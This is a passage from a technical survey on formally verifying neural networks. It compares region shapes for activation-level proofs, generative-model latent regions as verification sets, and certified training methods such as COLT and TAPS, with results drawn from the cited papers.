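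*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) finds patterns at a single layer, which suits a proof that starts partway through the network. It trains a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions about which neurons are active, to predict whether the output has the desired property. A solver then checks each pattern with one call. If the proof starts from the pattern alone, an active neuron can take any positive value, so the region also needs a recorded maximum for each active neuron. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) notes that defining such flexible regions by hand is impractical. There is still little evidence from large models. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool for inferring these properties, reports an initial study of vision-language models and leaves language models to future work.

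### Size and scaling

A radius has to be judged against how much each neuron varies. Pixels share one scale, but hidden neurons don't. If one neuron ranges over 100 units and another over 0.1, a radius of 1 is a hundredth of the first range and ten times the second. Dividing each neuron's change by its typical spread $s_i$ corrects this and turns the ball into an ellipsoid. The upper bound becomes

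$$a \cdot c + d + \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i s_i^2 a_i^2},$$

which costs no more to compute than the bound for a ball. Casper and colleagues trained models with both kinds of limit and found no clear difference. The choice may matter more in a proof, which has to allow for unnatural values of the quieter neuron that a gradient attack might never try.

Casper and colleagues clip all the neurons in a batch to one shared minimum and maximum, so a neuron whose activations usually stay small can still go far outside its own range. Separate limits for each neuron are safer. To bound $g$ over a ball clipped by a box, a verifier can compute one upper bound for the ball and one for the box and keep the smaller. Both bounds are sound because the clipped region lies inside both the ball and the box.

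Sparse changes are harder to split into cases, but they are easy to bound. Jermyn's suggested limit of 10% allows changes to 409 neurons in a layer of 4,096, and there are far too many ways to choose those neurons to check each one. But a linear formula $a \cdot x + d$ reaches its maximum when the adversary changes the neurons with the most influence. If neuron $i$ can move by at most $r_i$ from $c_i$, the bound is $a \cdot c + d$ plus the sum of the 409 largest values of $|a_i|r_i$. When all neurons have equal influence, the adversary's effect is about a tenth of what it would be in the full box. The region still contains unnatural activations, since the changed neurons need not be consistent with the others.

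### Sentences and the embedding gap

The best measurements of these trade-offs come from Casadio and colleagues. They wanted to place a small verified classifier in front of a chatbot to recognise when a user asks whether it is human or asks for medical advice. The encoder, Sentence-BERT, has 22 million parameters and is $f$, and the small classifier is $g$. The competition benchmark safeNLP, which Ladner and colleagues describe, comes from this work and has the same set-up.

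A region of vectors is supposed to represent a set of sentences with the same meaning, and the embedding gap is the mismatch between the region and that set. Most vectors in a region don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can invert the encoder to see which sentences the region contains. The encoder may also place sentences with different meanings close together. For example, the language model Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as a question about whether it enjoys conversation. If a region contains both questions, a proof guarantees that the classifier gives both the same label, which is wrong for the second.

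Casadio and colleagues built one large box around all the training sentences of a class and trimmed it to exclude training sentences of the other class. They also built cubes of fixed size around each sentence, and boxes that each contained a sentence and rewritten versions of it. The rewrites came from typing errors, from changes such as repeating or reordering words, or from Polyjuice, a language model that produces variations of a sentence. All the boxes were rotated.

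They call the share of regions that a verifier proves "verifiability". They call coverage "generalisability" and measure it on automatic rewrites of the training sentences, with 144,500 rewrites for the questions about being human and 11,209 for the medical ones. The verifier ERAN relies on enclosures without splitting, while Marabou is slower but can in principle settle every case. The width below is the side length of a cube with the regions' average volume.

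| Region | Width | Coverage | ERAN proved | Marabou proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions about being human** | | | | |
| One box for the class | 0.46 | 50.9% | 0% | – |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0.10 | 38.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Boxes around word-level rewrites | 0.10 | 47.7% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| **Medical questions** | | | | |
| One box for the class | 0.52 | 37.1% | 0% | – |
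| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0.10 | 28.5% | 5.0% | 38.0% |
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 97.9% | – |
| Boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | 0.12 | 28.7% | 50.1% | 61.6% |

The single box had the best coverage in both datasets, but ERAN could not prove it in either. The smallest cubes were easy to prove but nearly useless, since those for medical questions contained only 10 of the 11,209 rewrites. Shape matters as well as size, because boxes built from word-level rewrites had better coverage than cubes of about the same volume and were easier to prove. For medical questions, the Polyjuice boxes had about the same coverage as the larger cubes but were much easier to prove.

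Volume exaggerates how much wider one box is than another. The single box for the questions about being human has more than $10^{19}$ times the volume of a word-level box, but widening a box 4.6 times in each of its 30 dimensions is enough to produce that difference. A modest change in width can therefore determine whether a verifier can prove a region.

The coverage figures in the table include regions that the verifier failed to prove. In a later experiment with a mixture of typing errors, word changes and Vicuna rewrites, Casadio and colleagues counted only the proved boxes, which contained 2.9% of the rewrites of questions about being human and 58.8% of the medical ones. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised these figures to 19.0% and 70.1%. Discarding rewrites whose vectors differed too much in direction from the original sentence's vector then raised them slightly more, to 21.7%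 and 70.6%. Coverage of new questions from users may be lower, because the test sentences are rewrites of training sentences.

Adversarial training also raised the share of regions in the table that Marabou proved, from 11.7% to 45.1% for the word-level boxes and from 61.6% to 82.2% for the Polyjuice boxes, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Adding the Polyjuice rewrites to the training data instead lowered the share for the Polyjuice boxes to 38.2%. Oversized regions were still rarely proved. ERAN never proved the single box, and it proved at most 6% of boxes around 250 clusters of sentences.

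How many regions are verified also depends heavily on the verifier. On the Polyjuice boxes and the network trained for them, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4%, Marabou 82.2%, ERAN 57.4% and CORA 29.1%. CORA proved 55.7% with zonotopes in place of boxes. The strongest tools do not accept zonotopes, so nobody knows how well they would do with zonotopes. The encoder also affects the result. In the later experiment, Marabou's share for medical questions fell from 73.5% to 20.2% with a larger encoder of 1.3 billion parameters, and to 24.9% with one of 2.7 billion.

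Two people compared 290 of the rewrites with the originals to check whether they kept their meaning. For Vicuna's rewrites of questions about being human, one judged that 78% still belonged to the same class and the other 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. If a rewrite has changed class, a region built from it includes the wrong meaning before any proof begins. Casadio and colleagues also looked for proved boxes that contained a rewrite from the other class. In the worst case, 3 of 3,400 boxes did, including one that contained a version of "Are you a chump?". They found none for medical questions. This search can only find errors among the sentences they tried.

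### Testing coverage against verifiability

A practitioner can run the same comparison on any network by first fixing the property and the layer, then setting aside activations from inputs that weren't used to train the network or build the regions. Paraphrases of one sentence should all go into the same set, or the coverage will look better than it is.

Then grow the regions. To contain an activation $h$, a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r_i$ must grow by a factor of

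$$\gamma(h) = \max_i \frac{|h_i - c_i|}{r_i}.$$

A value of 1 or less means $h$ is already inside. Computing this factor once for every held-out activation gives the coverage at every size. *Outside the Box* sizes its monitors this way, and in one experiment on digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. A proof for one size also holds for every smaller size, so a verifier can use binary search to find the largest provable version of each box.

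Plotting the share of regions proved against coverage, with one point for each size, helps to compare region shapes. In ERAN's results for medical questions, the share of cubes proved falls from 97.9% at 0.1% coverage to 5.0% at 28.5%, while 50.1% of the Polyjuice boxes are proved at almost the same coverage. A better shape raises the share proved at every level of coverage, whereas changing the size only trades one for the other. Running an attack at each size helps to separate the regions that contain a violation from those that a stronger verifier might prove.

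The plot should also show the share of held-out activations that fall inside a *proved* region, since few inputs may reach the regions that pass. This share typically rises as the regions grow and falls once the proofs start to fail, so a natural choice is the region size at which it peaks. Cheng and colleagues used validation data in a similar way to size a monitor for stop signs. As they allowed more neurons, up to three, to differ from a recorded pattern, the share of images that set off a warning fell from 32.9% to 4.6%. Among the images that set off a warning, the share that the network had misclassified rose from 10.1% to 54.5%.

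Finally, a control region where verification should fail helps catch errors. The single box around a whole class is a reasonable choice, but a stricter control contains a real activation on which the network violates the property. Stretching a box until it contains the activation of a misclassified sentence produces such a control. No sound verifier can prove the property there, so a reported success means that the region is empty, the property is written incorrectly or the program has a bug. An adversary that succeeds in every region, even small ones, is also a warning sign. Jermyn treats this as evidence that the adversary has too much freedom, and suggests starting with tight limits and loosening them as the model becomes more robust.

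## Can a generative model's latent space supply a better region?

Boxes, balls and convex hulls have fixed shapes that may fit real data badly. A generative model instead learns a shape from the data. Its decoder $G$ turns a short code $z$ into an image, so a plain box or ball of codes becomes a curved set of images. To verify a network $N$ over that set, the verifier joins the two networks and tries to prove that

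$$\text{for every } z \in S,\quad N(G(z)) \text{ satisfies the property,}$$

where $S$ is now a set of codes. Every image it has to consider is an output of $G$.

A proof over a region of the generative model's latent space covers the whole tested network plus the decoder's layers in front of it, while a proof over the tested network's own activations skips the lower layers. The result is about inputs, so we don't have to work out which inputs land in a region of hidden activations, but we do need to know which real inputs $G$ can produce. If the proof fails, the counterexample is an image a person can look at.

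A decoder can exclude the impossible activations in the two-neuron network whose activations always add up to 1. Over the full square of activations, the largest output was 0.5, at the impossible corner (1, 1). If a decoder produces the activations from a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, with $G(z) = (z,\ 1 - z)$, that corner is excluded and the true maximum is 0. IBP still returns 0.5 because it bounds $z$ and $1 - z$ separately, but linear relaxation gives a bound of exactly 0 because the $z$ terms cancel. The decoder has replaced a region gap, which no verifier could close, with a relaxation gap that a better verifier can close. The studies below use decoders that generate images or simple curves, not hidden activations.

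### Paths between two images

The simplest set of codes is a line segment. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then join the two codes with a segment. The decoder turns points on this segment into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. They aim to prove that a second network, which detects 40 attributes such as baldness, gives the same answers for every picture decoded from the segment.

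Zonotopes and other convex enclosures fail at this because a convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless blend of two heads. On a similar task with handwritten digits, two zonotope methods could not prove anything.

The paper's own method, ApproxLine, tracks the line itself through the network. A linear layer maps a segment to another segment. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, so the method splits it there and propagates each piece. This is exact, but on the face networks it often produced too many pieces to fit in the GPU's memory. ApproxLine therefore encloses runs of short neighbouring pieces in boxes, which it propagates by IBP, and keeps the longer pieces exact. The decoder, which is needed only to describe the region, has 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector has 24,676, so the decoder makes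 up three quarters of the network to be bounded.

The same procedure can bound probabilities. It tracks the share of the original line that each piece came from. Adding up the shares of the pieces on which the detector is certainly right gives a lower limit on the share of the line with the right answer, and including the undecided pieces gives an upper limit. For 100 pairs of faces, the two limits were on average less than 0.002 apart and took under 30 seconds to compute. Random sampling often failed to reach this precision within a minute, and its limits would have held only with 99.99% confidence.

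When the head turned, the detector's answers for 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line in the worst case. Moving a code in the direction that adds a moustache provably left the answers for 30 attributes unchanged, including baldness and youth. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Where it changed, the detector may have been wrong or the decoder may have drawn a beard. The proof can't distinguish between these because it only establishes whether the two networks agree. It also doesn't cover codes beside the line, which has no volume in a space of 32 or 64 dimensions.

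### Neighbourhoods in every direction

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) lets the code vary in every direction at once. It verifies the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) for handwritten digits, with no classifier after it. A VAE's encoder gives each image a mean code and a standard deviation for every entry of that code. Each entry can move from its mean by up to a set number of standard deviations, and the property to verify is that the decoded image stays within a squared distance of 40.97 from the original.

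This threshold is the median squared distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. It is generous, because for about half of the images, some image of a different digit would fall within it.

The method describes each ReLU by quadratic constraints. If a ReLU has input $x$ and output $y$, the conditions

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y\,(y - x) \le 0$$

together force $y$ to equal the larger of 0 and $x$. The solver gives each constraint a non-negative weight and computes a bound from the weighted sum. It tunes these weights by gradient steps, like the slopes in linear relaxation, and every choice gives a sound bound. Keeping products such as $xy$ in the calculation preserves information about how neurons vary together, which IBP loses. The standard solvers for this kind of problem, called semidefinite programming, need memory that grows with the fourth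 power of the number of neurons. In the new method it grows only in proportion to that number.

On the decoder, which has about 10,000 activations, IBP could prove the property for half of the test digits only up to a radius of about 0.01 standard deviations, while the semidefinite method could do so up to about 0.5. At radii up to 0.1, the share of digits proved by the semidefinite method was close to the share that a PGD attack failed to break, so a better verifier could prove few additional digits. However, Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap between bound and attack widened in image classifiers as the networks grew.

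### Learned distortions such as fog

Nobody can write down a formula for all the ways in which fog might change a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the changes from pairs of images, one clean and one altered. They train a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes the clean image $x$ as well as the code and returns an altered version of $x$. A further network predicts from $x$ a centre $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each entry of the code. The learned set of alterations is

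$$\{\, G(x,\ \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,z) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta \,\}.$$

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) put a classifier behind such a decoder and tried to prove that the classifier's answer is right for the whole set. The decoder ends in one sigmoid per pixel value, 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph, and splitting cannot make these curved functions linear. Their verifier first bounds each sigmoid with one line above and one below, then looks for a counterexample. If the counterexample relies on a sigmoid output that doesn't match its input, the verifier adds a bound with a single bend, which passes through the true point and excludes the false one. It then searches again, so the extra work goes mainly to the sigmoids that block the proof.

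For each of the first 100 correctly classified test images, they raised the radius in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could not decide a case within 20 minutes. The table gives the largest radius proved, averaged over these images. The ranges cover several combinations of decoder and classifier.

| Verifier | Digits, shear | Photographs, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 0.080–0.104 | 0.120–0.219 |
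| The same with branch and bound | 0.106–0.139 | 0.154–0.273 |
| The same with refined sigmoids | 0.118–0.157 | 0.172–0.287 |

The radii are measured in standard deviations of the latent code. The scale depends on the decoder, so a larger radius with a different decoder does not necessarily mean a stronger distortion.

In another test with fixed radii, the verifier certified 76 of 100 digits against shear at a radius of 0.1, but only 4 at 0.2 and none at 0.5. The counts for fog at the same radii were 84, 64 and 11. Changes in brightness were much easier to certify against, and the verifier succeeded on 89 digits and 86 photographs at 0.5.

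Certification also showed a difference between two training methods that both gave about 79% accuracy on digits that the decoder had sheared. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier certified 73.8% of the images for one and 37.0% for the other. Part of this difference may come from the second network being harder to bound.

### When does the decoder capture the real shift?

A proof about decoded fog is useful only if real fog looks like it. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a real altered version of $x$. The decoder captures it well if some code $z$ satisfies

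$$\|z\| \le \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big\|G(x,\ \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,z) - \tilde{x}\big\|^2 \le \beta$$

for small $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The region of radius $\alpha$ then contains a close copy of $\tilde{x}$. Wu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Wong and Kolter, which guarantees such a code under two conditions.

During training, an encoder sees both $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ and gives a distribution of codes for the pair. The first condition is that images decoded from this distribution have an average squared error of at most $E$. The second is that this distribution is close to the one predicted from $x$ alone. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which must be at most $\tfrac12\sum_i K_i$, where $K_i$ sets the limit for the $i$th entry of the code. The theorem then holds with

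$$\alpha = B\,r + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}, \qquad \beta = \frac{E}{1 - q}.$$

Here $r$ is the radius of a ball that contains a share $1 - q$ of a standard normal distribution, and $B$ depends on the $K_i$ and approaches 1 as they shrink.

$\beta$ comes from averaging the error over the codes in a central ball, which contains a share $1 - q$ of the encoder's codes. This average is at most $E/(1 - q)$, so at least one code in the ball has an error no larger than that. The second condition keeps the encoder's distribution near the predicted one, which places this code within $\alpha$ of the centre.

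In practice $\alpha$ is large. For photographs with common corruptions, Wong and Kolter report an average KL divergence of 69.3. For a pair with this value, $\sum_i K_i$ is at least 138.6, so $\alpha$ is at least 11.8 before adding $Br$. The average radii that Wu and colleagues proved for fog were below 0.3, and a theorem that needs a radius of 11.8 doesn't show that a ball this small contains real fog. The radius actually needed may be smaller, because Wu and colleagues trained their own decoders, whose divergence may be lower, and because a real foggy image may have a much closer code than the theorem guarantees.

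Someone has to measure this by searching the proved ball for the best match to each held-out altered image. Wong and Kolter ran such a search over their regions. For the corrupted photographs, the best code in the region gave an error of 0.005, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary reconstruction. They also note that real VAEs may be unable to reach the theorem's ideal limits.

Even when $\beta$ is small, the real image $\tilde{x}$ is only near the region, so the classifier could be right about the decoded copy and wrong about $\tilde{x}$. To cover $\tilde{x}$, the verifier would have to prove the property for $N(G(x, \mu(x) + \sigma(x)z) + e)$ with every error $e$ of squared length up to $\beta$. This would add a small ball of arbitrary pixel changes around each decoded image, which would bring back some of the unrealistic inputs that the decoder was meant to exclude. Wu and colleagues do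 not include this error in the property they verify.

### Controllers that steer by camera

In control problems, the code can have a physical meaning. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Here the generator turns the aircraft's state into a plausible camera image. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a network that maps a few state variables to a steering command. Existing tools can then analyze how the aircraft and controller behave together over time and prove that the aircraft stays safe.

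*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that safety is also easier to define in terms of the aircraft's state than in terms of pixels. It says there is no established way to model the wide range of images a real camera might deliver. The guarantee applies to an aircraft with the GAN in place of its camera.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) build their regions from a VAE's latent codes. They recorded camera images and steering commands from a car on a simulated single-lane track and compressed each 80-by-64-pixel image into a code of eight numbers. For each range of steering commands, the region is the convex hull of the corresponding codes, slightly enlarged. α,β-CROWN then checks that the decoder and controller together keep the steering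 within that range.

α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both controllers in under a second each. With images of varying brightness, proving that a left-turn image never leads to a right turn, and the reverse, took about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. Proofs over pixel changes took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds. Starting from eight numbers instead of 5,120 evidently saved more time than the decoder's extra layers added. When the brightness varied by up to 20%, one controller no longer satisfied one of the five properties, and at 50% the other failed two.

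The weak point is the step from codes to correct labels. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that every code in the hull of, say, the left-turn codes decodes to an image of a left turn. They argue that this follows from the decoder's continuity, but a continuous decoder can still turn a mixture of two left-turn codes into a straight road or a blur. They also describe the labels as the simulator's steering commands, but their formal definition groups the images by the output of the controller under test. Under that definition, if the controller wrongly steers left on an image of a right-hand bend, that image would help define the left-turn region, and the proof would count the error as correct behaviour.

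### Guarantees for most codes

Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) warn in *Verification of deep probabilistic models* that very large code values can make a decoder produce "garbage outputs", although such values hardly ever occur. A proof over every possible code would then fail because of codes that don't matter in practice. They instead prove that, for every permitted input, the property holds with high probability over randomly drawn codes.

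To do this, they choose a box of codes and compute a linear formula $a \cdot z + d$ that is at least as large as the violation everywhere in the box. A positive violation means that the property fails. The probability of failure is then at most

$$P(a \cdot z + d \ge 0) \;+\; P(z \text{ lies outside the box}).$$

If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, both terms are easy to compute. Suppose that a code has two entries, the box runs from −3 to 3 in each, and the formula is $0.3z_1 + 0.4z_2 - 1.5$. The formula equals 0.6 at the corner (3, 3), so it doesn't prove the property for the whole box. But $0.3z_1 + 0.4z_2$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it reaches 1.5, three standard deviations above the mean, with a probability of 0.13%. Codes fall outside the box with a probability of 0.54%. Adding the two probabilities proves that the property fails for less than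 0.7% of codes.

A larger box reduces the second term but usually loosens the formula, so Dvijotham and colleagues adjust the box by gradient descent. In their small experiment, a decoder with 64 neurons in each hidden layer predicted curves that should rise from 0 to 1, and the limits proved for 99% of codes generally rose as they should. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) extends this kind of proof to networks that are themselves random and to other distributions over inputs.

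Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a definition requiring that, for at least a share $1 - \delta$ of random codes, *every* code within a distance $\varepsilon$ leads to the right class. They searched for violations rather than estimating this share by drawing codes and running a verifier around each. A good estimate needed tens of thousands of these checks, and each took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes at the time.

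All these probabilities are for codes drawn from the generator's distribution. If the probability of any event differs by at most $\tau$ between generated and real images, a failure rate of at most 0.7% on generated images implies a rate of at most $0.7\% + \tau$ on real ones. Nobody knows how to put a useful limit on $\tau$ for photographs. These rates also don't apply to an attacker, who will look for codes that cause failures instead of drawing codes at random.

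### Errors of the generator

Even ordinary latent codes sometimes decode badly. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. All five rated 63 near-perfect, but 4 were rubbish or got the wrong label. A proof that covers the codes of those 4 would have to show that the network gives the right answer for images that may not have one.

*VeriFlow* is designed to exclude unlikely images. It uses a flow, a generative model that also runs backwards, like the one in the fairness method LASSI, so every image has exactly one code. For any chosen share of the modelled distribution, such as 95%, the most probable images that make up that share correspond to a ball of codes. With the paper's preferred Laplace distribution, a code is in the ball if the absolute values of its entries add up to at most some radius. Linear constraints can describe this ball, which makes it suitable for verifiers.

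Such a ball still contains extreme codes. With 100 entries, each with an average absolute value of 1, a ball containing 95% of codes has a radius of about 117. It therefore includes the code with one entry at 117 and all the others at zero, although a randomly drawn entry exceeds 10 in absolute value only about once in 22,000 draws. A worst-case proof has to cover the decoder's output for that code. This is the same problem that remote corners cause in high-dimensional boxes, and using codes with few entries, as Parameshwaran and Wang do, reduces it.

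The opposite error, leaving out real cases, is more dangerous because the proof then succeeds without covering them. Fijalkow and Gupta's results show that a generator's coverage depends heavily on its training data. All their classifiers scored above 99% on the standard test set. On digits from a GAN trained on the same kind of images, they scored between 97.8% and 99.6%. When the GAN's training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, the scores fell to between 92.8% and 97.7%. A proof based on the first GAN would have left out many of the distortions that lowered the scores.

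Two GANs trained on separate halves of a dataset of digits gave nearly the same results. Fijalkow and Gupta take this as a sign that the choice of generator matters little if it is good and well trained. But both GANs would miss anything absent from the full dataset. Similarly, a generator trained on ordinary text or images will probably never produce a rare trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048.

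For this reason, some researchers use generative models mainly to look for failures. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Toledo and colleagues were the first to use models of the environment to focus both attacks and proofs on meaningful inputs. It also concludes that testing guided by the data distribution finds more meaningful faults but cannot give a deterministic guarantee of safety. Wu and colleagues want people to inspect both the generated images and the counterexamples. A counterexample that looks wrong to the people inspecting it would show where the generator needs more training data.

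Held-out data can reveal some of the real cases that a generator leaves out, which inspecting counterexamples cannot do. With a flow, one can run each held-out image backwards to get its code, then measure the proved region's coverage by counting how many codes fall inside it. The same check could serve as a runtime monitor. With a VAE or a GAN, one has to search for a code that reproduces the image, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such code exists.

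## Can a network be trained so that the bound holds?

A well-chosen region helps only if the network behaves well throughout it and a verifier can prove that it does. Training can help with both. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares networks with the same seven-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained against PGD attacks classified 72.4% of the test images correctly even when a strong attack could change every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove that robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. For another network, trained partly on a sound bound, α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 65.1% of the test images.

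For any region $S$ and any training example,

$$\text{loss found by an attack} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case loss over } S \;\le\; \text{sound bound on the loss}.$$

Adversarial training lowers the first of these, and the other two may stay high. Certified training lowers the bound, which limits all three.

With two classes and a margin of $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Suppose an attack can push the margin down to 0.5, raising the loss to 0.47, while the verifier can only prove that the margin stays above −1, which gives an upper bound of 1.31 on the loss. The true worst-case loss lies between these values. Adversarial training would try to reduce the loss of 0.47, while certified training would try to reduce the bound of 1.31.

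### The objective for latent adversarial training

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), which introduced latent adversarial training for image classifiers, found that classifiers trained against attacks on their inputs were robust to those attacks but still highly vulnerable at their hidden layers. This vulnerability is a reason to train on hidden activations.

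To turn latent adversarial training into certified training, we replace its inner search by a bound. For each wrong class $j$, let $u_j(x)$ be a sound upper bound on $g_j(h) - g_y(h)$, the amount by which the score of class $j$ exceeds that of the correct class $y$, over all $h$ within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. Cross-entropy loss grows with each of these differences, so inserting the bounds gives a limit on the loss anywhere in the ball. The objective becomes

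$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y_i} e^{u_j(x_i)}\Big).$$

If an example's term is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), every $u_j$ is negative, which proves that the network assigns the right class to every activation in that example's ball. IBP and linear relaxation can both supply the $u_j$, because gradients can pass through their calculations back to the weights.

Most recent methods for certified training add an attack to the bound. MTL-IBP, one of the simplest, uses a weighted average of the loss under a PGD attack on the image and the IBP loss. The same mixture for latent adversarial training would be

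$$(1-\alpha)\,L\big(g(f(x_i) + \hat\delta_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \alpha \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y_i} e^{u_j(x_i)}\Big),$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the perturbation that PGD finds and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A mixture with $\alpha < 1$ is no longer an upper bound on the loss. This is harmless as long as a verifier checks the finished network separately.

### COLT: attacks in one layer after another

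Where Kolter and Wong minimise a bound on the loss over a convex enclosure, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT) runs an attack inside one. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced it as a contest between a verifier, which encloses the activations, and an adversary, which looks for points in the enclosure that would make the proof fail. It proceeds in stages:

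1. Train the whole network against PGD attacks on the pixels.
2. Freeze the first layer. For each training image, compute a zonotope around the activations that the permitted pixel changes can produce after that layer.
3. Search this zonotope for a point with high loss, and train the remaining layers to do better there.
4. Freeze the next layer, move the zonotope one layer further in, and repeat to the end of the network.

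The search in step 3 changes the zonotope's factors $\beta$ in the direction $G^\top \nabla_h L$, where $G$ is the matrix of the zonotope's directions. It then clips each entry of $\beta$ to the range from −1 to 1, so the result is always inside the zonotope.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) gives the rest of the objective. At each stage, COLT adds a penalty for every ReLU in the next layer whose input can have either sign. If the input's limits are $l < 0 < u$, the penalty is proportional to $-l \cdot u$, which is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the line joining its endpoints at $l$ and $u$. To avoid a jump between stages, COLT gradually raises the weight on the new region from 0 to 1 while lowering the weight on the previous one.

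COLT only estimates the zonotopes' limits during training, using random projections to save time, so the training regions may not be strictly sound. The final certificate doesn't depend on them, because a verifier starts again from the pixels. It tries linear relaxation first and, if that fails, uses an exact solver for part of the network. On the code page *COLT* (2020), Balunovic and Vechev warn that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

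At a radius of 2/255, COLT reached a standard accuracy of 78.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.5%. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the classification stays correct under every permitted change. The best concurrent method reached 71.5% and 54.0%.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, reran COLT and certified the network after each of the four training stages. Certified accuracy rose from 40.0% after the first stage to 48.2%, 57.7% and 59.6% after the next three. The share of images that withstood an attack on the third hidden layer also rose, from 47.5% to 62.1%. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since each stage added 200 passes through the data, but the increase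 is large enough to suggest that attacking the hidden regions also helps.

### TAPS: training both parts together

Freezing has a drawback. The lower layers never receive a gradient from the attacks that come after them, so they don't learn to produce tight enclosures. The upper layers must instead learn to tolerate loose ones. COLT is also slow, taking almost two days for a four-layer network according to Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*. Their method, TAPS, trains all the layers at once:

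1. Cut the network into $f$ and $g$, and use IBP to compute a box around all the activations that the permitted pixel changes can produce at the cut.
2. For each wrong class, run a separate PGD attack on $g$ inside the box, looking for the activation where that class's score most exceeds the correct one.
3. Put the largest differences found into the loss formula above, in place of the $u_j$.
4. Multiply this loss by the ordinary IBP loss of the whole network, and update all the weights.

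Step 2 needs one attack per class because a single attack on the overall loss can end at a correctly classified point while the box still contains misclassified ones.

Step 4 needs a gradient for the lower part, which affects the attack only by moving the limits of the box. This gradient isn't well defined, so TAPS supplies a substitute. If a neuron's limits are $l$ and $u$ and the attack ends at $\hat h$, then TAPS treats the derivative of $\hat h$ with respect to $l$ as

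$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - 2\,\frac{\hat h - l}{u - l}\Big),$$

with the mirror image for $u$. For a neuron that runs from 0 to 1 and an attack that ends at 0.1, the lower limit gets a weight of 0.8 and the upper limit gets none. When the attack ends exactly halfway, neither limit gets any.

The box makes the loss too high and the attack makes it too low, and TAPS relies on these errors partly cancelling. Both can occur in the two-neuron network whose activations always add up to 1. The box is the unit square, which includes the impossible corner (1, 1). An attack that starts close to that corner climbs to it and returns 0.5, although the true output is always 0. An attack that starts where the sum is below 1.5 has no slope to follow and returns 0, which is correct only by luck. On a small digit classifier, where an exact solver could compute the true worst case, the TAPS loss had the smallest average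 error. The next best method was SABR, which finds an adversarial image and then applies IBP to a small box around it. SABR's average error was about five times that of TAPS and about a sixth of IBP's.

Mao and colleagues also tested how much the IBP loss in step 4 contributes. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the full method gave a certified accuracy of 93.6%, and verification took about 7 seconds per image. Without the IBP loss, the network withstood attacks on 94.5% of images, but the verifier certified only 17.5% and needed over 13 minutes per image on average. The figures for this second network cover only the part of the test set that the verifier could process in two days. Training against attacks within a region that a verifier has computed therefore does not alone make a network easy to verify. Latent adversarial training has no bound term, so there is little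 reason to expect its networks to be verifiable.

The position of the cut also affects accuracy. For photographs at 2/255, leaving the last five ReLU layers to the attack, instead of applying IBP to the whole network, raised certified accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6% and standard accuracy from 67.3% to 75.1%. These gains depend on a strong verifier, since the share of images that IBP alone could certify fell from 53.5% to 24.4%. At 8/255, the best cut left only one ReLU layer to the attack.

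### AdvIBP and attacks in loose enclosures

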